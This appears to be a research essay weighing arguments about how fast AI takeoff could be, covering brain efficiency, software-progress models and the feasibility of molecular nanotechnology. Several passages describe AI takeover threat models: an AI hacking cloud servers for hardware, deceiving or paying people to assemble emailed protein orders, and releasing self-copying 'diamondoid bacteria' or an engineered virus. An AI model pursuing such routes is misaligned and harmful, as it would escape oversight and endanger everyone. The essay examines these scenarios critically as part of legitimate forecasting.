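A takeoff can come from better software running on existing chips, from more chips, or from better chips. In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes said he expected someone to first find algorithms that match the brain in some respects, and to willingly run them on banks of GPUs drawing hundreds of kilowatts. The system's ability might then rise quickly because programmers improved the code, it trained for longer, or it got more hardware, either from its developers or by hacking into cloud servers. He left out better chips because they take too long to make.

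The brain's distance from physical limits matters mainly for how much chips can improve. Habryka made this point in 2023, when he said that an AI can't change the thermodynamic efficiency of its hardware by rewriting its own code. Cannell replied that his efficiency argument was mostly relevant to nanotechnology, because it suggested that even an enormous effort in that field would not produce computers much better than GPUs.

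In the prize thread, John Wentworth said he basically accepted Cannell's summary of the physics but found it "not-at-all sufficient" to support Cannell's conclusions about foom. Cannell replied that nobody could prove or disprove foom beyond doubt, but that his claims at least undermined Yudkowsky's argument for it. Under DaemonicSigil's post, another critic argued that a slightly superhuman AI that designed much better hardware would be dangerous even if its software could not improve overnight. Cannell said he had reviewed the engineering literature and thought hardware that much better was very unlikely any time soon.

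Cannell told Habryka that if one accepts that an AI has no easy route to nanotechnology, the main question about a fast takeoff is how much room for improvement remains in software and in scaling laws (the regular way models improve with more computation and data).

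## Does an efficient brain leave little to gain from better software?

If a better learning method reaches the same ability with a hundredth of the operations, a company's existing chips can do the work of a hundred times as many. A takeoff on existing chips would have to get most of its speed from such gains, because Cannell's bound on the world's chip stock leaves few extra chips for an AI to seize. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that software is unlikely to improve suddenly by many orders of magnitude.

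He uses video games as an analogy. Every few years a new machine gave programmers several times more computing power, and they soon learned to use nearly all of it. No engineer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because game programmers knew roughly what picture they wanted the machine to draw. Without knowing what the best learning method looks like, researchers can't judge in the same way how close the current one is.

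### Two searches, one answer?

Cannell thinks well of the brain's software mainly because evolution and AI researchers searched separately and found much the same solutions. His most detailed evidence, in *Brain Efficiency*, is vision. People need only about a dozen steps to recognise an object, and the early stages of the visual system look well designed. The retina mostly registers how each spot differs from its surroundings, which compresses the picture because neighbouring points are usually alike. The first visual area of the cortex then picks out edges and similar patterns. Artificial networks that learn from natural images do the same in their first layers, so reliably that engineers suspect a mistake when those patterns are missing.

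The small number of steps doesn't show that the brain sees with few operations, because a circuit can finish in the minimum number of steps while using ten times more connections than it needs. The number of operations determines how much a better method could save. Cannell says circuit size is a more complex matter, and he gives no overall figure for it.

Cannell extends the result beyond vision by arguing that the cortex is a general learner, whose visual areas would learn to process sound if they received it. But a general learner can still do well at some tasks and badly at others, just as people are good at recognising faces but bad at multiplying large numbers. One critic complained that Cannell had made a complete argument about hardware but had supported his claim about general reasoning only with the example of vision and some remarks about current AI. Cannell accepted that the software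 argument was "softer and less quantitative", but pointed to his record of predicting that scaled-up neural networks would succeed.

The evidence from other animals is weaker. Primates, whales and elephants each evolved very large brains and long lives. Cannell gives figures of about 20 billion neurons in the human neocortex, 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale's and 6 billion in the elephant's. But all three groups inherited the neocortex from a common ancestor, so evolution enlarged the same design three times, which doesn't rule out a better design that no mammal ever had.

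Deep learning gives Cannell a second search to compare with the first. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), pointed out that the two searches were not independent, because AI researchers took neural networks from neuroscience. He gave more weight to ideas that researchers devised for machines and only later recognised in brains, arguably including temporal-difference learning, in which a learner adjusts each prediction towards the next one. Byrnes agreed with Cannell that there may be only one practical way to build a general learner, and that different people might therefore arrive at it independently, as they did with the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into frequencies. But he did not see how the brain's efficiency supported this, since a very different algorithm could come equally close to the same limits.

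### A lifetime of learning, counted in operations

Cannell estimated that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. He put the training of GPT-4, the largest language model of early 2023, at about 10²⁵ and called the model "proto-AGI". If a machine trained with roughly a brain's lifetime of computation has roughly a brain's abilities, its software can't be many orders of magnitude worse than the brain's.

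The match depends on what one counts. GPT-4's training run used about 10²² memory operations by Cannell's estimate, while a brain's lifetime takes 10²³ to 10²⁵. By that measure GPT-4 had between a tenth and a thousandth of a human upbringing. (He also gives GPT-3 a figure of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times too high, since OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³.)

Machines compare less well with people on how much data they need to learn. Cannell credits an older person with about 10 billion words, a generous figure that assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. GPT-3 learned from about 100 billion. He extrapolated from how such models improve with size and estimated that a model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. He thinks part of the gap exists because people learn what words refer to by seeing and handling things, and because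 they choose what to read.

More recent training runs also suggest that the brain uses computation better than AI models do. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models whose training used over 10²⁵ operations, the top of Cannell's range for a person. None of them could then do all of an AI researcher's job. Either his figure for the brain is too low, or those models' software used computation much less efficiently than a brain does.

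If the second explanation is right, the brain's efficiency is a reason to expect large software gains. Cannell himself wrote in 2022 that with "the remaining secrets of the brain" a team could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month or less, for about $1 million. The GPUs would run 1,000 copies of the model, which would pool what they learned. A company with 100,000 similar GPUs could run 100,000 copies and gather the same amount of experience in about seven hours, if pooling still worked at that scale. Matching the brain after years of using worse software would be enough to make the change sudden.

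Cannell answers that researchers will close this gap gradually. In a footnote, he says he has found room to improve software by perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but thinks developers will need much of that improvement just to reach powerful AGI. Whether any is left for a takeoff depends on how inefficient the first such system is. A very well-funded project can reach human level with inefficient software and make it more efficient afterwards.

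### Did AlphaZero learn better or just practise more?

Yudkowsky had cited DeepMind's AlphaZero as a sign of how far AI could pull ahead of humans. The program surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied in 2023 that AlphaZero had used 5,000 of Google's AI processors to play far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime, and that it learned no more from each game than a person does.

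His 2022 essay had claimed instead that AlphaZero matched human data efficiency, reaching champion level after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years at 4,000 a year. He based this on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, but he multiplied these to get 4 million positions when the product is 400 million. At his rate of about 100 positions a game, that makes 4 million games, or a thousand years of professional play. DeepMind's paper gives 21 million games for the full run at Go. The later version of the argument is therefore right.

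Cannell also compared how much AlphaZero and a human player learn from positions they only imagine while choosing a move. If AlphaZero learned as much from each step as a brain does, and took its steps a million times faster, it should reach in five minutes the level a person reaches in ten years. It took about 30 hours, some 360 times longer. Part of the difference comes from how many clock cycles a chip spends on each position, but the comparison again favors the brain's learning method.

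Cannell attributes AlphaZero's success to the simplicity of its world. A very small network can predict everything that happens on a Go board, so a cortex-sized network is mostly wasted there, while larger networks keep doing better in the real world. A commenter objected that the machine's advantage should then shrink as games get more complicated, yet an AI had already beaten the best human players at Dota 2, a far more complex video game. Cannell answered that Dota 2 is still a simple world, since one cheap processor core can simulate it perfectly, and he suggested driving as a better test. Waymo's driverless taxis have since had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, by the company's own analysis. They seem to have done it as AlphaZero did, through a very large amount of practice, in their case billions of miles in simulation.

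For forecasting takeoff, though, it matters little whether an AI surpasses humans by practising more or by learning better. An AI that can practise a skill in simulation can gain centuries of experience in a day. Some parts of AI research allow such fast practice, because a program can train a tiny network, score it and try again within minutes, but some ideas can only be tested in a large and expensive training run.

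### Could brains and neural networks both be wasteful?

FeepingCreature, a reader of the 2022 essay, thought that Cannell had compared two systems of the same kind. If a brain and a neural network need similar amounts of computation for a task, both might still use orders of magnitude more than necessary. Cannell thought this ignored the many other ways in which evolution had come close to physical limits. Another commenter supported FeepingCreature's point with the example of arithmetic, at which people and GPT-3 are both terrible compared with a few ordinary processor instructions.

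Cannell replied that arithmetic belongs to traditional computer science, and that AGI means doing what the brain does efficiently. The commenter noticed that this definition makes Cannell's claim true whatever happens. If someone found a simple program, with nothing like a neural network in it, that derived equations of physics from experimental data, the task would no longer count as a test of the brain under this definition. Cannell put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such programs exist for most of what brains do. That is reasonable as a bet about the next program, but it gives no estimate of how many such programs exist.

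Byrnes suggested that a better method than the brain's might use long runs of quick steps, which neurons are too slow to perform. A programmer who must calculate a sine in two clock cycles has to store an enormous table of answers. With ten cycles, a much smaller table is enough, and with 200 the program needs almost no table. Evolution may likewise have used a great deal of memory to avoid long runs of steps. Cannell replied that a step-by-step method has to keep fetching data from distant memory, and that the energy needed to move the data cancels out what the method saves in operations. This is a good answer for a whole mind built that way, but it is weaker against Byrnes's actual proposal, a large parallel network with a small fast processor attached, since people already get a lot out of pocket calculators.

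Byrnes's larger disagreement with Cannell was about present-day AI. He thinks the brain learns less like deep learning than Cannell believes, and a major theme of his *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* is that the brain runs a kind of algorithm that nobody in AI has invented yet. In 2022 both men thought that existing data centres were probably powerful enough for AGI and that only knowledge of the algorithms was missing. Cannell expected that knowledge to arrive soon after many groups could afford enough hardware, because "ideas are cheap, hardware is not", and he gave AGI a 75 per cent chance by 2032. Byrnes doubted that ideas come so easily. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for passing probabilities through a network of connected facts, in 1982, and Byrnes could not see why nobody had done so in 1962. He would not have been surprised if the algorithms came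 10 or 20 years after sufficient hardware. A longer gap would leave more hardware available when someone found the algorithm.

### What do exceptional people show?

A commenter asked Cannell why software could not keep improving in whatever way distinguished Einstein from an average person, since Einstein's brain was about the same size as anyone else's. Cannell thought fame exaggerates the difference, because whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit. He accepted that some programmers are about ten times as productive as others, and attributed this partly to talent and partly to an earlier start and years of concentrated work. But he thought ability levels off, because he knew of nobody ten times better than John von Neumann among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

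The plateau is evidence about people but only weak evidence about machines. Cannell had suggested that harmful mutations hold most people back and that the most intelligent come close to the brain's full potential. Another commenter answered that genetic studies don't support this, and that intelligence, like height, depends mostly on many common gene variants that each add a little. No one has inherited close to all the favourable variants, so the most intelligent people so far may not be near the limit even of what human genes allow. Developers can also copy software. If the best researcher does as much as ten average ones, a company that runs a thousand copies of its best AI researcher gets the work of ten thousand average ones without a new algorithm.

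### How much room do forecasters give software?

One commenter, who believed that AIs would soon improve themselves, expected software to become 10 to 1,000 times better before slow and expensive hardware became the limit, with a hundredfold gain within 6 to 12 months. The commenter expected the first few generations to take a few months each and to improve by less than a factor of two. A hundredfold gain takes almost seven doublings, so later generations would have to come much faster.

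Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out when that would happen in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine that AIs take over AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then means more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but good ideas also get harder to find. They combine the two effects in a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, and if r is below 1, progress slows down, however much room for improvement remains.

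If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency and nothing else slows progress, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take one month.

| r | Time for a 100-fold gain | Time for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6.6 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 4.9 months | 7.2 months |
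| 2 | 3.1 months | 3.4 months |

How far software is from its limits matters a great deal when r is 0.7 but hardly at all when r is 2. So even a perfect estimate of that distance would not be enough to determine how fast a takeoff could go. Past estimates of r, for software ranging from chess engines to image recognition, fall on both sides of 1, with several above it.

Davidson and Tom Houlden followed in August 2025 with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, that full automation would at first speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, and that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement remain before software reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would arrive in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress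 would.

They use the brain to estimate part of the remaining room for better software. Suppose the first AI able to replace researchers takes 10²⁸ operations to train and a person's lifetime takes 10²⁴. Learning as efficiently as a person would then give a gain of four orders of magnitude. Any further gain has to come from beating the brain, and nobody has measured how much room there is to do that. That room matters for the bigger outcome, ten years of progress. Training runs have recently grown four- to fivefold a year and software has improved about threefold, so ten years of progress amounts to eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. Cannell's "few" would not allow that, though it might just allow three years of progress.

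Cannell's point that each round of self-improvement needs a new training run is also a challenge to these forecasts. Davidson argued in a separate paper that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing one, because developers can use better software to shorten their runs as well as to build stronger models.

Byrnes forecasts a more sudden takeoff because he expects it to come from a new kind of AI, closer to the brain than language models are. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a version of Yudkowsky's foom scenario in which a small team succeeds with very little computing power. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it may need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. By his reading, the AI 2027 scenario allows millions of person-years for the same step. Forethought's model is based on the present kind of AI, so its measurements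 of past progress can't test Byrnes's forecast.

He considers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. In *Foom & Doom 1* he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. He offers the torpedo-shaped baseball bat of 2025 as one exception. The example gives his case limited support, because a bat is a simple object that few people were trying to redesign, while thousands of researchers work on learning algorithms.

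### What has software progress been like?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of gains from better software. Ege Erdil, one of the winners of the contest over Cannell's essay, worked on it. The paper compared systems from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an estimated range of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, and more than a ten-thousandfold gain over eleven years. Neural networks were therefore far from their limit in 2012, but these gains don't show how much improvement is left.

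In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations from small models one at a time to find where the gains came from. They could account for less than a factor of ten this way. Most of the rest came from the change to transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run. This partly supports Cannell, because one large change and more hardware produced much of the gain, but it also supports Byrnes, because that one change contributed so much.

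A public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips gives a cleaner, though small, test. Training took 45 minutes at the start in May 2024 and under three minutes by early 2025, about a fifteenfold gain in less than a year. By the end of 2025 it still took about two minutes. Gains on this fixed task are getting harder to find, as they would with an r below 1. However, some of the tricks work only for tiny models, and the contest rewards tuning one design, so its results are weak evidence of what a new design could do.

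Measurements of AI ability reflect improvements in both software and hardware. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. It measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Forecasters can use this trend to estimate when AIs might take over research projects, but not to work out how much of the gain came from better algorithms, because developers were also spending far more on computing.

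### Has AI made AI research faster?

METR has also tested experimentally whether AI helps programmers. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source programmers had chosen from their own projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected to be faster and still believed afterwards that they had been. In February 2026 METR reported that the same programmers now appeared to be 18 per cent faster with AI, with a range from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited programmers appeared to be 4 per cent faster. METR warned that the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers now refused to take on tasks without AI.

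Staff at AI companies report much bigger gains. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), employees estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic did not conclude that this had doubled the overall pace of its progress, and thought doubling would take a much larger gain per person. These estimates are self-reported, and METR's first experiment showed how wrong such impressions can be. But even a real fourfold gain in productivity can speed up overall progress by much less. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI speeds up fourfold and the other half on waiting for experiments, the project goes only 1.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast researchers would only double its pace.

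The main dispute about Forethought's model is how far that limit applies after full automation. Automated researchers with unlimited time to think might design smaller and better experiments, or they might find that nothing replaces a large run. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the question with data on staff and computing budgets at four leading AI companies. With one way of measuring experiments, they found that research effort substitutes easily for computing power, so a software explosion could happen without more chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found almost no substitution, so a shortage of chips would stop the explosion.

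## Does biology's weakness support the case for molecular nanotechnology?

A takeoff driven by better software would have to run on existing chips, but an AI that could build its own machines molecule by molecule would escape that limit. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could do this resembles his argument about the brain. He says flesh is far weaker than diamond, so evolution left plenty of room for better machines.

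The idea comes from Drexler, who suggested in 1981 that learning to design proteins would let people build molecular machinery that holds reactive molecules in exact positions. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* turned this into a forecast for general readers.

Drexler began with cells, which show that molecular machines work. Ribosomes build proteins by following programmed instructions, and some bacteria swim with a reversible rotary motor. All of these machines keep working despite thermal vibration. Some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations because their enzymes proofread the copy.

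Drexler then argued that protein is a poor material. Protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze when chilled and cook when heated. Just as people use hands of flesh to make steel tools, he expected protein machines to make tougher molecular machines. Some of these, which he called assemblers, would bond atoms in almost any stable pattern and could build more assemblers.

Anyone who thinks such machines are possible has to explain why evolution didn't produce them. Drexler answered that evolution works by small changes and that a cell can't shut down while it replaces its machinery. The system of DNA, RNA and ribosomes makes only proteins, so evolution never had a real chance to develop an alternative. He added that engineers had already outdone biology elsewhere, since alloy steel is ten times as strong as bone.

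### Why protein is softer than diamond

A protein is a long chain of amino acids held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Breaking a typical covalent bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts. But a protein works only when the chain folds into the right shape, and much weaker attractions among its charged and oily parts hold the fold in place. Heat tends to unfold the chain and nearly cancels these attractions, so unfolding a whole protein typically takes only 0.2 to 0.6 electronvolts, less than a fifth of the energy needed to break one carbon bond. In diamond, four covalent bonds hold each atom to its neighbours and there is nothing to unfold, which makes it hundreds of times stiffer than most proteins.

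Stiffness matters because heat pushes every part away from its place. If s is the stiffness of whatever holds the part, the typical distance it wanders is

σ = √(kT/s)

At room temperature, thermal motion makes an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, roughly what Drexler's designs call for, jitter by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Myosin, the motor protein in muscle, has a stiffness of around 0.002 newtons per metre and jitters by about 1.4 nanometres, or nine such bond lengths. An arm as flexible as myosin can't pick out one atom on a surface. Enzymes still do precise chemistry because they wrap around the molecules they work on and hold them at several points.

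Drexler worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. Some of its estimates compare with biology like this:

| Quantity | Biology | *Nanosystems* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength | Spider silk, about 1 gigapascal | 50 gigapascals | 50 |
| Assembly steps per second by one machine | Ribosome, about 20 | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Motor power per cubic metre | Bacterial swimming motor, about 2 × 10⁷ watts | 10¹⁵ watts | 50 million |

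The figures in the third column are calculations for machines that nobody has built. The motor figure applies only to a tiny motor, because a large block of them would produce far more heat than any coolant could remove. The strength figure is the best supported, because it follows from the strength of carbon bonds. The speed comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in red blood cells, already handles up to a million molecules a second, and ribosomes are slow partly because they wait for the right amino acid to drift in and then check it.

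### Ordering proteins by email

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky described how an AI might get to such machines by designing proteins and ordering them from laboratories by email. The AI pays somebody to mix the contents of the vials that arrive, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins form a crude device that takes instructions, perhaps from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker, and the AI uses this device to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology. He imagined this might take about a week.

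He returned to the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. There the machines end up as "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once. He meant this as a minimum, because he thought a superintelligence would find something at least as effective. Some critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but he wrote that he heard less from them after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020.

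That reply is fair, but predicting folds is only the first step. The AI also has to design proteins that respond to instructions and can build something tougher than themselves. Protein's weakness is a reason to want the final product, but it doesn't make either of these steps easier.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer story that depends less on Drexler's ideas and in which the AI's first weapon is an engineered virus. Cannell, who rejects the nanotechnology scenario, accepts in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that an AI could kill much of humanity with a virus, though he expects this to be very difficult.

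### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon cages called fullerenes. He set out his objections in a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, whose subtitle said that the robots Drexler imagined would arrive "never". A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a nanometre across. Smalley argued that an assembler would need a finger to control each atom, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in that space. He argued that they would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would not come off.

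Drexler and Smalley debated this in letters published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't make anything that water destroys. Biology produces no silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't use water. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together in a dry desktop factory, without enzymes or swarms of self-copying robots. He said that holding molecules in the right places would prevent most unwanted reactions and allow a million steps a second.

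Smalley was not satisfied, because he thought that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably this way to be "a very, very short list".

Smalley's objection about fingers failed because Drexler's designs had none. He also overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing almost no water. But he was right to ask how many reactions would work, which only experiments could answer. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies that molecular manufacturing could reach, and recommended experiments.

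Drexler also argued in his last letter that moving parts shrunk by a factor of a million would move back and forth a million times as often, so a factory built from them would produce a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. Cells already have this advantage over ordinary factories, because ribosomes are only about 20 nanometres wide.

### Machines that use the shaking

Richard Jones, a British physicist, gave a different reason for doubt in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of nanometres, water molecules constantly bombard objects, water behaves as if it were as thick as treacle, and surfaces that touch tend to stick. These effects would all hinder a shrunken gearbox, but cells depend on them. Proteins fold because water drives their oily parts together, the parts of larger molecular machines find each other by drifting and sticking, and many molecular motors are moved by heat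 and use energy to keep the motion in one direction. Jones therefore considered biology's softness a good design for these conditions.

Drexler's designs avoid the water by running in a sealed vacuum, and resist the shaking by being stiff. Jones accepted that this changes the problem, but in 2005 he listed difficulties that remained. The surfaces of very small solids often rearrange themselves, so a part may not keep its designed shape. A machine also has to bring in raw materials without letting stray molecules into the vacuum.

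His argument weakens the comparison between flesh and diamond, because a cell made of diamond would not be a better cell. It shows that Drexler can't use the success of cells as evidence that a dry factory would work, but not that such a factory is impossible.

### The case against diamond bacteria

Writers on LessWrong took up the dispute in 2023. bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, attacked the idea of microscopic machines that copy themselves and outdo living cells, with more than a dozen arguments from chemistry. The most important concern diamond:

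- Placing carbon atoms on diamond takes very reactive molecules, which need a high vacuum. A cell-sized machine could not keep one, because gas would leak in whenever it moved materials through its walls.
- Nothing removes carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures, so it is unclear how a machine with a diamond shell could divide.
- A rigid arm has no way to tell whether a reaction has happened. A flexible tip could, but it would flop about too much for the arm to place anything accurately.

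Because the machine would still need enzymes to make its fuel and parts, bhauth concluded that adding the arms to an ordinary living cell would be redundant.

In the most popular comment, Thomas Kwa objected that designs already existed for tools that place carbon on diamond and look nothing like enzymes. Another reader thought bhauth had set the wrong test by asking whether the machines would copy themselves faster than bacteria, some of which double in 20 minutes. In this reader's view, an AI could use engineered organisms to grow quickly and dry machines to make things that organisms can't, such as better computers.

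These criticisms are more serious for Yudkowsky's bacteria than for Drexler's factory. A desktop factory can have thick walls and ordinary vacuum pumps, and it doesn't have to divide. But the bacteria are the part of the scenario that spreads around the world on its own.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at what had happened when people tried to carry out Drexler's programme. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project called the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build complex structures by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a cage-shaped tool holding a pair of carbon atoms. Pressing the pair onto diamond released about 3 electronvolts, so that part was easy, but pulling the tool away took about 5, and nothing ensured that the carbon would stay behind. With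 germanium atoms in the tool, it came away with the tool in four simulations out of five. A later paper claimed that the transfer worked every time.

The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface was so difficult to image. titotal guessed that, at the rate of progress in 2023, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Advocates had a poor record of predicting when it would arrive. Yudkowsky, for example, guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010.

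Some readers defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that diamond bacteria were only his example of what a superintelligence might do. One of them argued that if someone predicts a saboteur will sink a ship, showing that the boilers can't explode does not prove the ship is safe. Another replied that if people always gave the boilers as their example, learning that the boilers are safe should make everyone at least a little less worried. The reply is right, and it is a reason to be less sure that an AI could act within days. It matters less to the claim that an AI would eventually find some way to win.

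### What chemists had built by 2026

In 1989 researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip, to spell the company's name in xenon atoms. In 2003 another group moved chosen silicon atoms using only mechanical force. These experiments rearranged atoms on a surface, whereas Drexler's assemblers would have to build upwards by making new bonds.

In May and June 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, published two preprints that come much closer to this. The company turned the usual microscope around. Tall molecules stand on a silicon wafer, and a flat-topped silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule serves as a probe for viewing the chip and as a tool that reacts with it. The tool is a small diamond-like cage with three legs and a germanium atom at the top, which holds a pair of carbon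 atoms capped with iodine. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it as follows:

1. They knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip's hydrogen-coated surface, which left two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They used a voltage to remove the iodine from a tool, away from the building site.
3. They switched the voltage off and brought the site towards the tool, going 50 picometres deeper on each attempt and taking an image after each one. (A bond between two carbon atoms in the pair is about 120 picometres long.)
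4. When the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the tool away. The germanium bond broke and the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, and extended pairs into four-atom chains by adding a second pair on top. The four placements in one sequence succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time.

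This answers the sticky-fingers objection for at least one reaction, since the carbon leaves the tool reliably. It also answers bhauth's point about sensing, because the image changes when the reaction happens, although detecting the change takes a laboratory microscope. But the work was done on silicon rather than diamond, and at 4 kelvin, where heat shakes the parts about one-ninth as much as at room temperature. Damian Allis, a co-author, therefore went too far in saying that the controversy over feasibility may have ended (Future Timeline, *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward*, 2026).

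The second preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on small details. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The germanium-carbon and carbon-silicon bonds are almost equally strong, so either can break. When carbon replaced the germanium, the tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, some of them at 77 kelvin. In several places the remaining silicon atoms then rearranged, which is the problem Jones had warned about.

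Even the best of these success rates are low for manufacturing. The four-step sequence succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. A run of 163 successes is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 2 per cent. Useful machines would need thousands or millions of steps, so builders would have to find and fix mistakes as cells do. Blue and colleagues have begun to do this, using a tool to remove stray silicon atoms.

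Chemists who work in water have gone further, with softer materials. They have designed DNA strands that fold into boxes, flasks and a device that attacked tumours in mice. In 2022 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built a rotary motor from DNA that turned at up to 250 revolutions a minute. It works as Jones said molecular machines should. Heat moves the rotor, and an alternating electric field biases that movement in one direction.

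Protein design has progressed fastest. In 1986 Drexler reported that some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon. In 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle made the first designed protein with a new kind of fold, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. Since 2023 his group has used AI models to generate many new proteins. In 2025 it reported new enzymes that break ester bonds, though natural enzymes are still much faster at most reactions. The group has also designed protein axles and rings that assemble themselves, but nothing drives them, so they turn at random. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at Caltech evolved an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, which no known organism does. That result counts against Smalley's claim that water-based chemistry can't go far beyond "the meat and bone of biology". Nobody has yet used designed proteins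 to build a machine out of anything stiffer than protein.

### Does a stronger material show the way to a stronger machine?

A physical limit far above what biology achieves shows that better parts can exist, but people may know this for decades without being able to make them. Researchers have known since the 1990s, for example, that single carbon nanotubes are many times stronger than steel. Yet commercial nanotube yarns are still no stronger than good carbon fibre, because the tubes slide past one another and nobody can grow long, flawless ones in bulk.

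Progress since 1986 fits this pattern. Drexler expected assemblers to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. *Drexler's nanotech forecast* examines what went wrong. Its author once thought that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if there had been credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was researching it, but has since abandoned that view. Lack of effort may still explain part of the delay, since the Nanofactory Collaboration had only one experimental team. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, updated in July 2026, offers a different explanation. Even people inspired by Drexler ended up with "wet, stochastic and dirty" projects, and Shalizi doesn't think this was because they were too stupid or conventional to see his point. The results from Ottawa support both explanations, because a company that kept trying did in a few years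 what titotal had described as too hard, but it has reached only the first step of the plan.

How fast an AI could do the rest depends on what it could work out without experiments. Yudkowsky's example of protein folding suggests that it could work out a great deal, since AlphaFold solved in a few years a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over those fifty years, whereas the two preprints from Ottawa report outcomes for about 700 reactions. An AI could add simulations, but accurate ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and simulations have given opposite answers about whether the germanium tool would release its carbon. One of titotal's readers replied that a patient AI could wait weeks or even months. That is reasonable if nobody is watching the AI, but waiting would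 remove the speed that made the original scenario so alarming.

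## Are living cells already near the best possible self-copying machines?

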